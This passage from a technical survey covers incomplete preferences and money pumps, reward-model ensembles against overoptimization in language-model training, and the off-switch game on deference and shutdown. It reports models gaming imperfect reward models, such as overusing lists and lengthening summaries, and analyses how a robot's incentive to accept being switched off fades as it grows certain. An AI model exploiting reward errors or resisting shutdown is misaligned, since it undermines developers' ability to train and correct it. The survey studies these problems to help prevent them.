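The policy never makes the council choose against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and the council can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose that, after the council gave up A+, the policy ruled out X for being worse than A+, and the only alternative, Y, was worse than X. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than A+. The council would have foreseen that it could only end up with something worse than A+, so it would have kept A+.

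Memory alone does not help a council that starts with the plain clinic (A), since it must accept the park (B) before it can reach A+. Under Thornley's later version, the Caprice Rule, the council looks ahead and sees that it can go from A through B to A+, so it does not stay with A.

Thornley also examined the theorems that AI researchers had cited as proof that an agent must either maximise expected utility or pursue dominated strategies, meaning ones that leave it worse off than another available strategy would. He found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes completeness as an axiom and does not concern exploitation. Dutch book arguments, which show that certain beliefs lead to sure losses on bets, constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete preferences. Gustafsson's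 money pumps are a more serious challenge, but they too depend on substantive assumptions such as decision-tree separability.

### Petersen's theorems

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a formal rule and proves that an agent following it avoids both kinds of failure. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. He calls it opportunistic, a stronger condition, if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even where its preferences would allow it to.

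His rule builds on strong maximality, which Richard Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) for agents whose preferences may be incomplete or intransitive. The agent discards every option it considers worse than another, then any option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. If its preferences are transitive, the second step changes nothing, because an option exactly as good as a discarded one is also worse than some other option.

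Petersen's version, dynamic strong maximality, applies this test to whole plans and adds a tie-break. If several plans pass the test now, the agent avoids any that was worse than another plan earlier. In the two-swap pump, the council can plan to keep A+ or to take the park, but not to end with the plain clinic. Once it has the park, A+ is no longer available, so the plain clinic passes the test again, but the tie-break excludes it because it was worse than A+ earlier. In the four-offer series, the rule allows only A+ and B+, so the council will not accept half a garden.

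The theorems require preferences that satisfy Suzumura consistency. This means that if a chain of options, each at least as good as the next, leads back to where it started, none of its steps can be a strict preference. Transitive preferences always meet this condition. Petersen proves three main results for agents that follow his rule:

- **Known outcomes.** An agent that reconsiders its plan at every step can reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start, and no others.
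- **Uncertain outcomes.** An agent that reconsiders its plan at every step also stays consistent with its earlier judgements, if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem can break this condition.
- **Backward induction.** An agent that predicts its own later choices gets the same protection without that condition on probabilities.

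The result for backward induction depends on the tie-break. Without it, an agent that uses Bradley's rule and predicts its own choices can still miss a sure gain. The proofs also assume a finite number of steps and precise probabilities, so they do not cover an agent with a credal set.

Incomplete preferences therefore do not, by themselves, make an agent exploitable. But an agent that leaves some pairs of options unranked cannot avoid both losses and missed gains if it considers only its current holding and the next offer. An agent holding the park should refuse to trade it for the plain clinic if it gave up A+ to get the park, but it may accept if it started with the plain clinic and A+ was never available. The agent therefore has to remember its past options, or form a plan and keep to it.

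### Completing preferences by contract

Wentworth changed his mind about committees after objections from the AI researcher Nate Soares. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that a system with incomplete preferences would benefit from committing to more complete ones. Its example is two friends who share a pizza and disagree about toppings. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy and the other vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. They can get stuck with mushroom unless they agree to give up some of their vetoes.

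The town's rewards can illustrate such a contract. Suppose a county plans to build plain clinics on 100 plots and parks on another 100. A health officer, who holds r1, and a recreation officer, who holds r2, must both approve every change. Developers offer to replace 50 of the plain clinics with parks, and all 100 parks with clinics that have gardens. The health officer vetoes every offer to replace a clinic, and the recreation officer vetoes every offer to replace a park.

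| Agreement | Plain clinics | Parks | Clinics with gardens | Total health | Total recreation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both give up every veto | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1,600 | 600 |
| Health gives up every veto, recreation gives up half | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1,050 | 1,050 |

If both officers give up every veto, recreation loses 400 points, so the recreation officer would not sign. Instead, the officers can toss a coin for each park to decide whether the recreation officer gives up the veto. On average, the number of parks then stays at 100 and 50 plain clinics become clinics with gardens, so both officers gain.

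Wentworth and Lorell show that a gain of this kind is possible for any system with strongly incomplete preferences that follows the veto policy and receives the necessary offers. Preferences are strongly incomplete when the system prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either. Once no three options fit this pattern, a single utility function can describe the system's trades, assigning equal utility to options it does not trade between. They conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because the system has a reason to keep making commitments until it acts as a utility maximiser.

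They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several weaknesses. The officers may disagree about how often each offer will come, so there may be no pair of probabilities that suits them both. More awkwardly, the officers look ahead when they sign the contract, but when they trade, they veto a swap without considering where it might lead.

Thornley's reply focuses on that mismatch. The contract improves on the veto policy, but an agent that looks ahead doesn't need it. If the agent sees that it can go from A through B to A+, the Caprice Rule already stops it from staying with A. If it can't see that A+ will become available, it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but a designer who wants them to stay incomplete can leave them incomplete.

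A commitment may not help even a short-sighted agent. Suppose the council must choose between A and B. There is a 50 percent chance that choosing B will later lead to an offer of A+, and otherwise choosing A will lead to an offer of B+. If the council chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p. If the chance of the A+ offer is 60 percent, committing to B reduces the risk to 40 percent, but only foresight can remove it. These improvements also depend on later offers to switch from the first choice, which are unlikely if that would mean swapping a finished clinic for a park.

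A further question is whether a randomised contract counts as an improvement for an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose a coin toss currently gives the town A on heads and B on tails, and a contract would change this to B on heads and A+ on tails. However the coin lands, the town cannot rank the new result against the old one. But before the toss, the contract changes a half chance each of A and B into a half chance each of A+ and B.

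Philosophers call this opaque sweetening. The principle of statewise maximality permits the town not to prefer the contract, because the old arrangement is certain not to give a worse result, but stochastic dominance requires the town to prefer it, because it offers better results with the same chances. Francis and Gustafsson defend stochastic dominance in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Evaluating lotteries by their expected score under a reward set also favors the contract, which is worth 5.5 under both r1 and r2, while the old arrangement is worth 5. Someone who accepts such a reward set therefore cannot reject the officers' contract merely because it uses coin tosses.

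### Completing preferences over time

The memory that protects an agent from money pumps may also fill in its missing preferences. After a council gives up A+ for the park, it will refuse to swap the park for a plain clinic, as if it ranked the park higher. Each option it turns down can restrict its later choices, so after many decisions it might behave like an agent with a complete ranking. Petersen calls this trammelling.

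He argues that it does not happen when the council knows what it may face. The council chooses a whole plan at the start from several acceptable ones, and carrying that plan out does not mean it was the only acceptable one. He compares this to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule had no preference between the two when it set off.

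In comments on the post, Wentworth objected that Petersen had only moved the completion to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as though it has complete preferences that favour that plan. Wentworth thought that, for someone who wants to redirect an AI system later, what the system does matters more than which other plans it could have chosen. Petersen replied that the set of acceptable options has not shrunk. An agent that chooses the park over A+ today might choose A+ if it faced the same choice again, which a strict preference for the park would not allow.

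A single run of choices usually fits some utility function, whether or not the agent has one. Thornley gives the example of an agent that swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for B+, an improved version of B. An agent that judged each swap separately by a single utility function would have to value A and B equally, so it should accept B+. But an agent that valued A most and planned all along to end with it could make the same choices. To distinguish this planner from an agent with incomplete preferences, an observer would need to repeat the choice under the same conditions and see whether the agent sometimes ends with something else.

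Petersen's view has more trouble with unexpected offers. Suppose the council chooses the park over A+, believes the matter is closed, and is then offered the plain clinic. It must keep the park to avoid ending up with something worse than A+. Its original plan could not have covered this offer, so Petersen accepts that the council's missing preference between the park and the plain clinic has, in effect, been filled in.

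He proves that, in cases without chance events, such completion is limited. If the surprises bring no new options, no completion occurs. If they do bring new options and the agent's preferences are transitive, the agent can still choose freely among options that are incomparable to each other and that no other option beats. The council can therefore still choose either A+ or B+ if it ever has both available.

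Petersen also gives a minimum number of options among which the choice must stay open. It applies when the options divide into classes such that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. A, A+, B and B+ form two such classes, clinics and parks, so the choice stays open between at least two options. But adding a single option can stop the minimum from applying. If the council could also leave the plot derelict, with a score of (−1, −1), it could compare that option with every clinic and every park. The options would then no longer divide into separate classes, although A+ and B+ would still be incomparable.

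Thornley replies that trammelling can add preferences but cannot reverse existing ones. Whatever the council has turned down, it will not come to prefer a plain clinic to the same clinic with a garden. A designer who needs an AI system to behave in a particular way can therefore rely on preferences it already has, and leave gaps only where filling them in would do no harm. This works only if the designer can tell which gaps are harmless, and Petersen agrees that whether a gap is harmless depends on the particular preferences and on the choices the agent will face.

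None of these results predicts what training does to incomplete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that training could act like their far-sighted designer, by favouring short-sighted agents whose preferences happen to be more complete. Thornley agrees that this might be an obstacle. But developers can also reward incompleteness. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024) uses a reward function that favours agents that choose at random between trajectories of different lengths. Researchers could measure the effect of training by repeating the small-improvement test as training proceeds. If the system starts to choose the clinic whenever a garden is added to it, and the park whenever a first-aid post is added to it, the system has begun to treat the two projects as equally good.

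## Reward model ensembles in language model training

Researchers who train language models against a reward set usually use an ensemble of three to five reward models, all trained for the same task. They combine the models' scores for each response into one number, which the optimizer maximises. They hope the models make different mistakes, so that if one scores a response too highly, the others will not.

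### Building an ensemble and combining its scores

Coste and colleagues built an ensemble by training the same network five times on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the order of the comparisons and the starting values of the last layer, which turns the network's internal description of a response into a score. They trained every member on all the data because reward models trained on less data perform worse.

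They compared three rules for combining the scores:

- **Mean:** take the average score.
- **Minimum:** take the lowest score.
- **Variance penalty:** take the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the level of caution.

Suppose an ensemble has two members, whose scores for the town's projects are the health and recreation scores from before. The clinic (A) gets 10 and 0, so its mean is 5, its minimum is 0 and its variance is 25. Small works (C) get 4 from both members, so they score 4 under every rule. The clinic ranks above small works under the mean but below them under the minimum. Under the variance penalty, it ranks above them only if λ is below 0.04.

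The mean gives limited protection, because an optimizer can raise it by finding responses that a single member greatly overrates. The minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, but it rejects good responses that one member underrates. The variance penalty lies between the two, but the appropriate λ depends on the units of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) instead subtracts the standard deviation, which doubles with the mean.

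### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived a single formula that connects the three rules. Take the members' scores for one response and give each member the same probability. Call this distribution p. An adversary can replace p with another distribution Q that favours the low scores, but has to pay b × KL(Q, p) for the change. The response's effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

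effective reward = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + b × KL(Q, p) },

where E_Q[r] is the average score under Q. A small b makes the change cheap, so it stands for little trust in the ensemble.

To solve this, let Q* be the distribution that multiplies each member's probability by exp(−r/b) and rescales the results to add up to one. Writing out the KL terms shows that, for every Q,

E_Q[r] + b × KL(Q, p) = b × KL(Q, Q*) − b log E_p[exp(−r/b)].

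Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative, and it is zero when Q equals Q*. The adversary therefore picks Q*, and

effective reward = −b log E_p[exp(−r/b)].

With b = 10, for example, Q* puts 73 percent of the probability on the member that gives the clinic a score of 0. The clinic's average score falls to 2.7, and adding the adversary's penalty of 1.1 gives an effective reward of 3.8.

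As b grows, any change becomes too expensive, Q stays at p and the effective reward approaches the mean. As b approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. For large b, the formula is approximately

mean − variance / (2b),

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2b). This is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution. Otherwise, it leaves out terms that depend on the distribution's shape.

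| b | Clinic, exact formula | Clinic, variance formula | Small works | Exact formula picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 5 | 5 | 4 | clinic |
| 20 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4 | clinic |
| 10 | 3.8 | 3.75 | 4 | small works |
| 2 | 1.4 | −1.25 | 4 | small works |
| close to 0 | 0 | far below 0 | 4 | small works |

The two formulas agree closely unless b is small. At b = 2, the variance formula gives the clinic −1.25, which is lower than both members' scores, so no weighted average of their scores could produce it. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure in an ensemble of ten, where eight members give a response a high score and two give it a low score.

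They nevertheless recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles. The exact formula is very sensitive to a single low score when b is small, and a small ensemble has too few members to show much of the distribution's shape. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71 percent for five members. They estimate it by dividing by one less than the number of members, whereas Coste and colleagues divide by the number itself. With two members, dividing by one less doubles the clinic's variance to 50 and lowers its value at b = 2 to −7.5.

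By default, Hahami and colleagues set b equal to β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, though they acknowledge that the two have different roles. This gives developers one less setting to tune, but it can result in extreme caution. A β of 0.01, which Coste and colleagues used in some of their training runs, would make λ equal to 50. In best-of-n sampling, which has no KL penalty, Coste and colleagues got the best results with a λ of 0.5. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning λ freely may compensate for variances that do not match the true uncertainty.

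The formula makes each rule's assumptions explicit, but it doesn't show that caution is correct. Hahami and colleagues also derive a mirror image, b log E_p[exp(r/b)], from a Bayesian argument with no adversary. This version raises the value of responses on which the members disagree, so the clinic is worth 6.2 at b = 10. A planner who trusts the probabilities and wants only the highest expected reward should use the mean, by the earlier argument about average rewards. The case for caution is that an optimizer searches many responses and tends to find those the ensemble overrates.

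### Scores with a different zero for each prompt

Taking the minimum score across an ensemble makes sense only if the members' scores are comparable, and ordinary training does not ensure this. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to a reward model's scores for each prompt changes none of its predictions. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the minimum and the median of an ensemble meaningless.

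For example, one member might score two responses 3 and 1, while another scores them 0 and 1. Adding five points to both of the second member's scores changes them to 5 and 6.

| Rule | First response | Second response | After adding 5: first | After adding 5: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | **1.5** | 1 | **4** | 3.5 |
| Minimum | 0 | **1** | **3** | 1 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | −0.75 | **1** | **3** | −2.75 |

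The winner under each rule is in bold. The first response has the higher mean with or without the constant, because the constant raises both averages equally. Adding the constant changes the winner under the minimum and the variance penalty. It can also change the winner under the formula with b, unless b is so large that the formula reduces to the mean.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison. The penalty favours the version of each reward model whose scores for a pair are centred on zero. The first member's scores become 1 and −1, and the second member's become −0.5 and 0.5. The first response then has the higher minimum score. Reward models that learn from ratings of single responses, such as labels for factual accuracy, do not need this correction.

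Centring is a convention that assumes the average of the two responses' scores should be the same for every ensemble member. This is reasonable if the members all estimate the same reward function, but if they represent different people, it assumes that the pair is worth the same to each person on average, which comparisons cannot establish. Centring therefore doesn't solve the general problem of choosing zeros and units for conflicting rewards.

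### Early results with ensembles

In 2023, Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. They followed the gold-model design, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. The ensemble members had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 percent compared with the average single reward model. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the improvement reached about 75 percent. With these noisy labels, the mean led to overoptimization, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

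In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2. Ensembles also gave gains beyond those from larger reward models or more training data.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human labels. They tested whether it matters how much training the ensemble members share. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, then turned each one into a reward model five times with different seeds. This gave them 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising online posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agree with their source.

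On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones predicted 71.4 percent of people's choices between summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they disagreed about the responses that optimization selects. At every model size, two models from different pretraining runs picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time on the first two tasks. Reinforcement learning made the models disagree even more about how to rank responses.

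A developer who checks reward models only on ordinary test data would therefore miss most of this uncertainty. Ensembles built from one pretraining run also miss part of it, because their members are too similar. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, the summaries chosen by the largest single reward models beat the starting model's in 85.3 percent of comparisons. The figure was 87.3 percent for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90 percent for an ensemble from five. However, the five-run ensemble costs much more to build, because pretraining is by far the most expensive stage.

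The combining rules generally differed little. The mean was usually the best or close to it, while the minimum did worse overall, although it slightly outperformed the mean with the smaller reward models on summaries. Hahami and colleagues say the minimum did worse because it uses only the lowest score. In a small ensemble, the lowest score is also very noisy.

The judge may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. In the gold-model design, the gold model's preferences are correct by definition, so the experiment cannot reveal a bias that the gold model shares with the ensemble, even if people would notice it. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their own work. Their main judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. When they switched to a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, they found more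 cases in which further training made the responses worse.

### Mistakes that every member makes

No combining rule can correct a mistake on which the whole ensemble agrees. If every member overrates answers in list form by two points, the mean and the minimum are both two points too high, and the variance is zero. Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes in the trained models' behaviour that their ensembles failed to prevent:

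- The assistant wrote about half its answers as lists. Only about 8 percent of the answers in the training comparisons had this form, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
- Summaries of online posts became twice as long.
- These summaries also copied about twice as much text from the posts.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became very short.
- They also left out numbers, which made them less specific.

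Some of these changes exaggerate a real preference. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, but the comparisons didn't support summaries as long as the ones the model learned to write. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the ensemble members all extend the patterns in their training data in the same wrong way. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but to underestimate it far from the training data, where optimization can lead.

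Using models from different developers may not solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school-level maths problems without showing it the correct answers. Four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families judged each solution, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes". Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the average reward kept rising. Much the same happened with a single judge. The four judges were not fully independent of the model in training, because it was one of them, but the other three stayed fixed.

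This failure is consistent with the theory, which assumes that errors cancel. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that averaging n reward models brings the trained model's true reward closer to the best achievable for a given KL penalty. The shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of reward models halves the bound. But the theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws from a distribution whose average is the true reward, which rules out shared errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work.

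### Cheaper substitutes

An ensemble of five reward models needs roughly five times the memory and computation of a single model of the same size. A developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between several small reward models and one large one. Researchers have therefore proposed several methods for getting the benefits of an ensemble from a single network.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave one network three last layers and used the lowest of the three scores. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, this achieved gold scores similar to those of three complete networks but needed one pass through the training data instead of three. However, all three last layers work from the same internal description of a response, so if that description leaves out whether an answer is true, none of them can recover it.

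Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from the last layer of an ordinary reward model. Let e be the list of numbers that describes a response just before the last layer, and let M be a matrix that summarises these descriptions for all the training comparisons. The uncertainty is proportional to

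√(eᵀM⁻¹e),

which is small for responses that resemble the training data and large for unfamiliar ones. Their method, AdvPO, then considers every last layer within a certain distance of the learned one, and trains the language model against the worst of them.

The adversary in AdvPO has to use the same last layer for all the language model's responses, whereas the minimum over an ensemble can use a different member for each response. An adversary that can choose separately for each response can make a good policy look worse than it is, as in the council's two-year plan. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately. AdvPO also measures each score relative to that of an acceptable reference response to the same prompt, which cancels the arbitrary constant.

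*Mitigating Reward Hacking* takes a different approach and looks at the direction of each training step. In the method it builds on, the language model writes several responses to a prompt. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error does the most obvious harm when it flips the sign. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how far the last layer would have to change to flip the sign:

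Δ = |advantage| / distance,

where the distance is between the response's internal description and the group's average description. They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the errors they want to guard against. Suppose ε is 0.1. A response with an advantage of 0.5 and a distance of 2 has a Δ of 0.25 and keeps 60 percent of its influence. If its advantage were only 0.1, Δ would be 0.05 and the multiplier would be −1, so training would push the response in the opposite direction.

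Ono and colleagues compared this method, SignCert-PO, with AdvPO and with a three-member ensemble that used the variance penalty. The table shows how often a separate judge preferred the trained model's response to a human-written reference.

| Task and language model | Before training | Single reward model | Ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
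| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on all four summary tests. On instructions, training against a single reward model made the responses worse. The ensemble prevented most or all of that damage but brought little improvement. Its members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size comparable. This may explain part of the gap, although larger members did not help on the smallest language model. Each ensemble result in the last four rows comes from a single training run.

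SignCert-PO gave the best results in five of the six tests in the table and took almost no extra time. Its advantage shrank as the models grew. It still needed a KL penalty, because with a coefficient of 0.001 the gold score collapsed whether or not SignCert-PO was used.

AdvPO and SignCert-PO both use a set of reward functions that is centred on one learned function and whose members differ from it only in the last layer. Eisenstein and colleagues object that methods of this kind capture the uncertainty from having few comparisons but miss the uncertainty from pretraining. Their results suggest that the uncertainty from pretraining is considerable.

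Another option is to combine the networks themselves. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) starts with a reward model that contains eight parallel parts, called experts. One expert is always active, and the model activates some of the other seven for each piece of text. After training, all eight are merged into a single network by taking a weighted average of their parameters. With reward models of 1.1 billion parameters, versions that used four or six of the optional experts at a time generally achieved higher gold scores than four-member ensembles under all three rules, but their scores still declined after peaking.

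The merged model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one, but it outputs only one score. That score doesn't show where the experts disagreed, so a system that needs to report its uncertainty would need another way to estimate it.

### Whether a cautious start helps

Developers can also keep a language model close to its starting point before they use an ensemble. They often begin with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on people's comparisons of responses without a separate reward model. A coefficient in DPO, also written β, controls how close the model stays. A model that stays close may produce familiar responses, which reward models can judge reliably in later training.

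Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report the opposite. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with three values of β, then continued training each version on maths problems with the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. They measured damage as the amount by which the ensemble's score exceeded the model's accuracy, each relative to its starting value, summed over the run. The total was 31.1 for the least cautious version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most cautious.

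The evidence for a general effect is weak. Three values would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. The KL penalty in the second stage also increased with β, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the first stage. The measure of damage is also unstable, because it divides by starting values that may be close to zero. For the least cautious version, the difference between the two relative scores fell as low as −3 million, but the total counts only positive differences.

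There are also problems with Sahoo and colleagues' explanation, which is that a high β makes the model's responses less varied and pushes them into regions poorly covered by the reward models' training data. The responses were almost equally varied in all three versions, and those of the most cautious version were closest to the training data. The proof in their appendix, which is meant to show that variety falls as β rises, shows that it increases. The ensemble's members did disagree more about the cautious versions' responses, by 2.09 points at the highest β compared with 1.80 at the lowest. This is a reason to repeat the experiment with more values of β and a fixed penalty in the second stage.

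All these experiments are small by the standards of 2026. The largest language model of publicly known size that any of these groups trained is the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The results don't show how well ensembles work for the most capable models. Larger reward models make fewer mistakes, but more capable language models may be better at finding the remaining ones. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed at every size they tested, up to 3 billion parameters.

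### Members that represent groups of people

The members of an ordinary ensemble estimate the same reward function from the same labels. Their disagreement therefore measures uncertainty about that function, not disagreement among the people who supplied the labels. If residents split 70 to 30 in favour of the clinic over the park, every member will learn the same gap between the two projects, given enough data. The variance will be close to zero, and the cautious rules will treat the clinic as a safe choice, although nearly a third of the town opposes it.

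To represent this kind of disagreement, each member has to learn from different people. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this in two stages. The first stage sorts the annotators into groups:

1. Start with one reward model for each group.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it.
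4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

The second stage aims to maximise the expected reward of the worst-off group, with the usual KL penalty. At each step, the method calculates every group's expected reward under the current language model, finds the group with the lowest, and trains the model to increase that group's reward.

This differs from taking the lowest score for each response. Suppose a language model recommends the clinic half the time and the park half the time. The lowest score is 0 for each recommendation, so an ensemble that uses the minimum gives this policy a value of 0 and ranks it below small works, which are worth 4. But each group gets an expected reward of 5 from the mixed policy, so MaxMin-RLHF ranks it above small works. As with the council's coin toss, each group is guaranteed this reward only on average, not from every recommendation.

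Chakraborty and colleagues first show how a single reward model fails a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 66.8 percent of one group's choices and 70.4 percent of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted 71.6 percent of its choices but only 42.0 percent of the minority's, which is worse than chance. They also prove a lower bound on how badly a single reward model can serve a group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the annotators falls.

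They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model and measured how often a GPT-4 judge, applying each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original's.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward model, first group ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The comparison with equal groups is the fairest because the sorting experiment also used equal groups. MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups, which suggests that a single reward model had lost information that could have helped everyone. But the test used only 50 prompts, and the simulated annotators fell into two distinct groups. The method sorted all the annotators correctly after four rounds. Real annotators may belong to several overlapping groups, and someone has to choose the number of groups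 in advance.

*MPO* (2025) also argues that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable, and that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. The method also requires a record of which annotator made each choice. An arbitrary zero point in one group's reward model can make that group look worst off.

A developer could combine the two kinds of ensemble by training several reward models for each group. Disagreement among one group's models would indicate uncertainty about that group's preferences, while disagreement between different groups' models would indicate a conflict between the groups. Collecting more comparisons could reduce the uncertainty but would not settle the conflict.

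## Deferring to people and accepting shutdown

When the functions in a reward set disagree, an AI system can also let a person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice with a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what she wants. The robot can do nothing, carry out its plan without giving her a chance to stop it, or propose the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

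### Why uncertainty makes deferring worthwhile

Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the person if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot thinks the plan has a 60 percent chance of being good. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person always judges correctly, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring is worth four points more because the decision can now depend on something the robot doesn't know, which is also why the planner's free question about r1 and r2 had value.

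Human error reduces the value of deferring. If the robot assigns probability p to the plan being good, and the person misjudges it with probability e, deferring is worth 10p − 10e, because she will stop some good plans and allow some bad ones.

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Act without asking | Defer, no errors | Defer, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
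| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

With these payoffs, deferring is better than acting when the person's error rate is lower than the robot's probability that the plan is bad. A larger loss from a bad plan strengthens the case for deferring. If a bad plan lost 100 points instead of 10, a robot that was 90 percent sure the plan was good would expect to lose one point by acting and gain 5.2 by deferring, even to someone who is wrong a fifth of the time.

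*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg and colleagues, 2017) made the model more formal by making it random whether the robot is uncertain and whether the person is rational. In this version, an irrational person always picks the worse option, an assumption Benavoli and colleagues consider unrealistic.

### A robot with nothing left to learn

The bottom row of the table points to a serious objection, which is that a robot's incentive to accept oversight fades as it learns. Once the robot is certain, it gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge and loses by deferring to an imperfect one. If asking has any drawback, the robot loses by deferring to a perfect judge too.

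A robot with justified certainty about what a person wants will do it anyway. But a robot that is certain of the wrong utility function has the same incentive to act, and the off-switch is mainly for that case.

Another reply is that the evidence rarely justifies certainty. Skalse and Abate showed that behaviour that determines a reward well enough for one environment can leave it largely undetermined if the environment changes slightly. But the remaining uncertainty matters only if it affects the decision. If every reward function still in the set ranks the plan above switching off, the robot has no reason to ask, however many functions remain.

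Designers could also try to stop the robot from becoming certain too easily. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Benavoli and colleagues, raises the question of whether designers could choose starting beliefs that favour deferring. The robot would then keep its incentive to defer for longer, but it would also ask more questions, and it could still lose the incentive eventually if it kept learning.

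The robot and the person may also disagree about facts. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge work by Garber and others showing that the guarantees of the off-switch game can then fail. For example, a robot may know exactly how much the person values a clinic and still expect her to stop a good one, because it thinks she is wrong about the building costs.

### Preferences as messages

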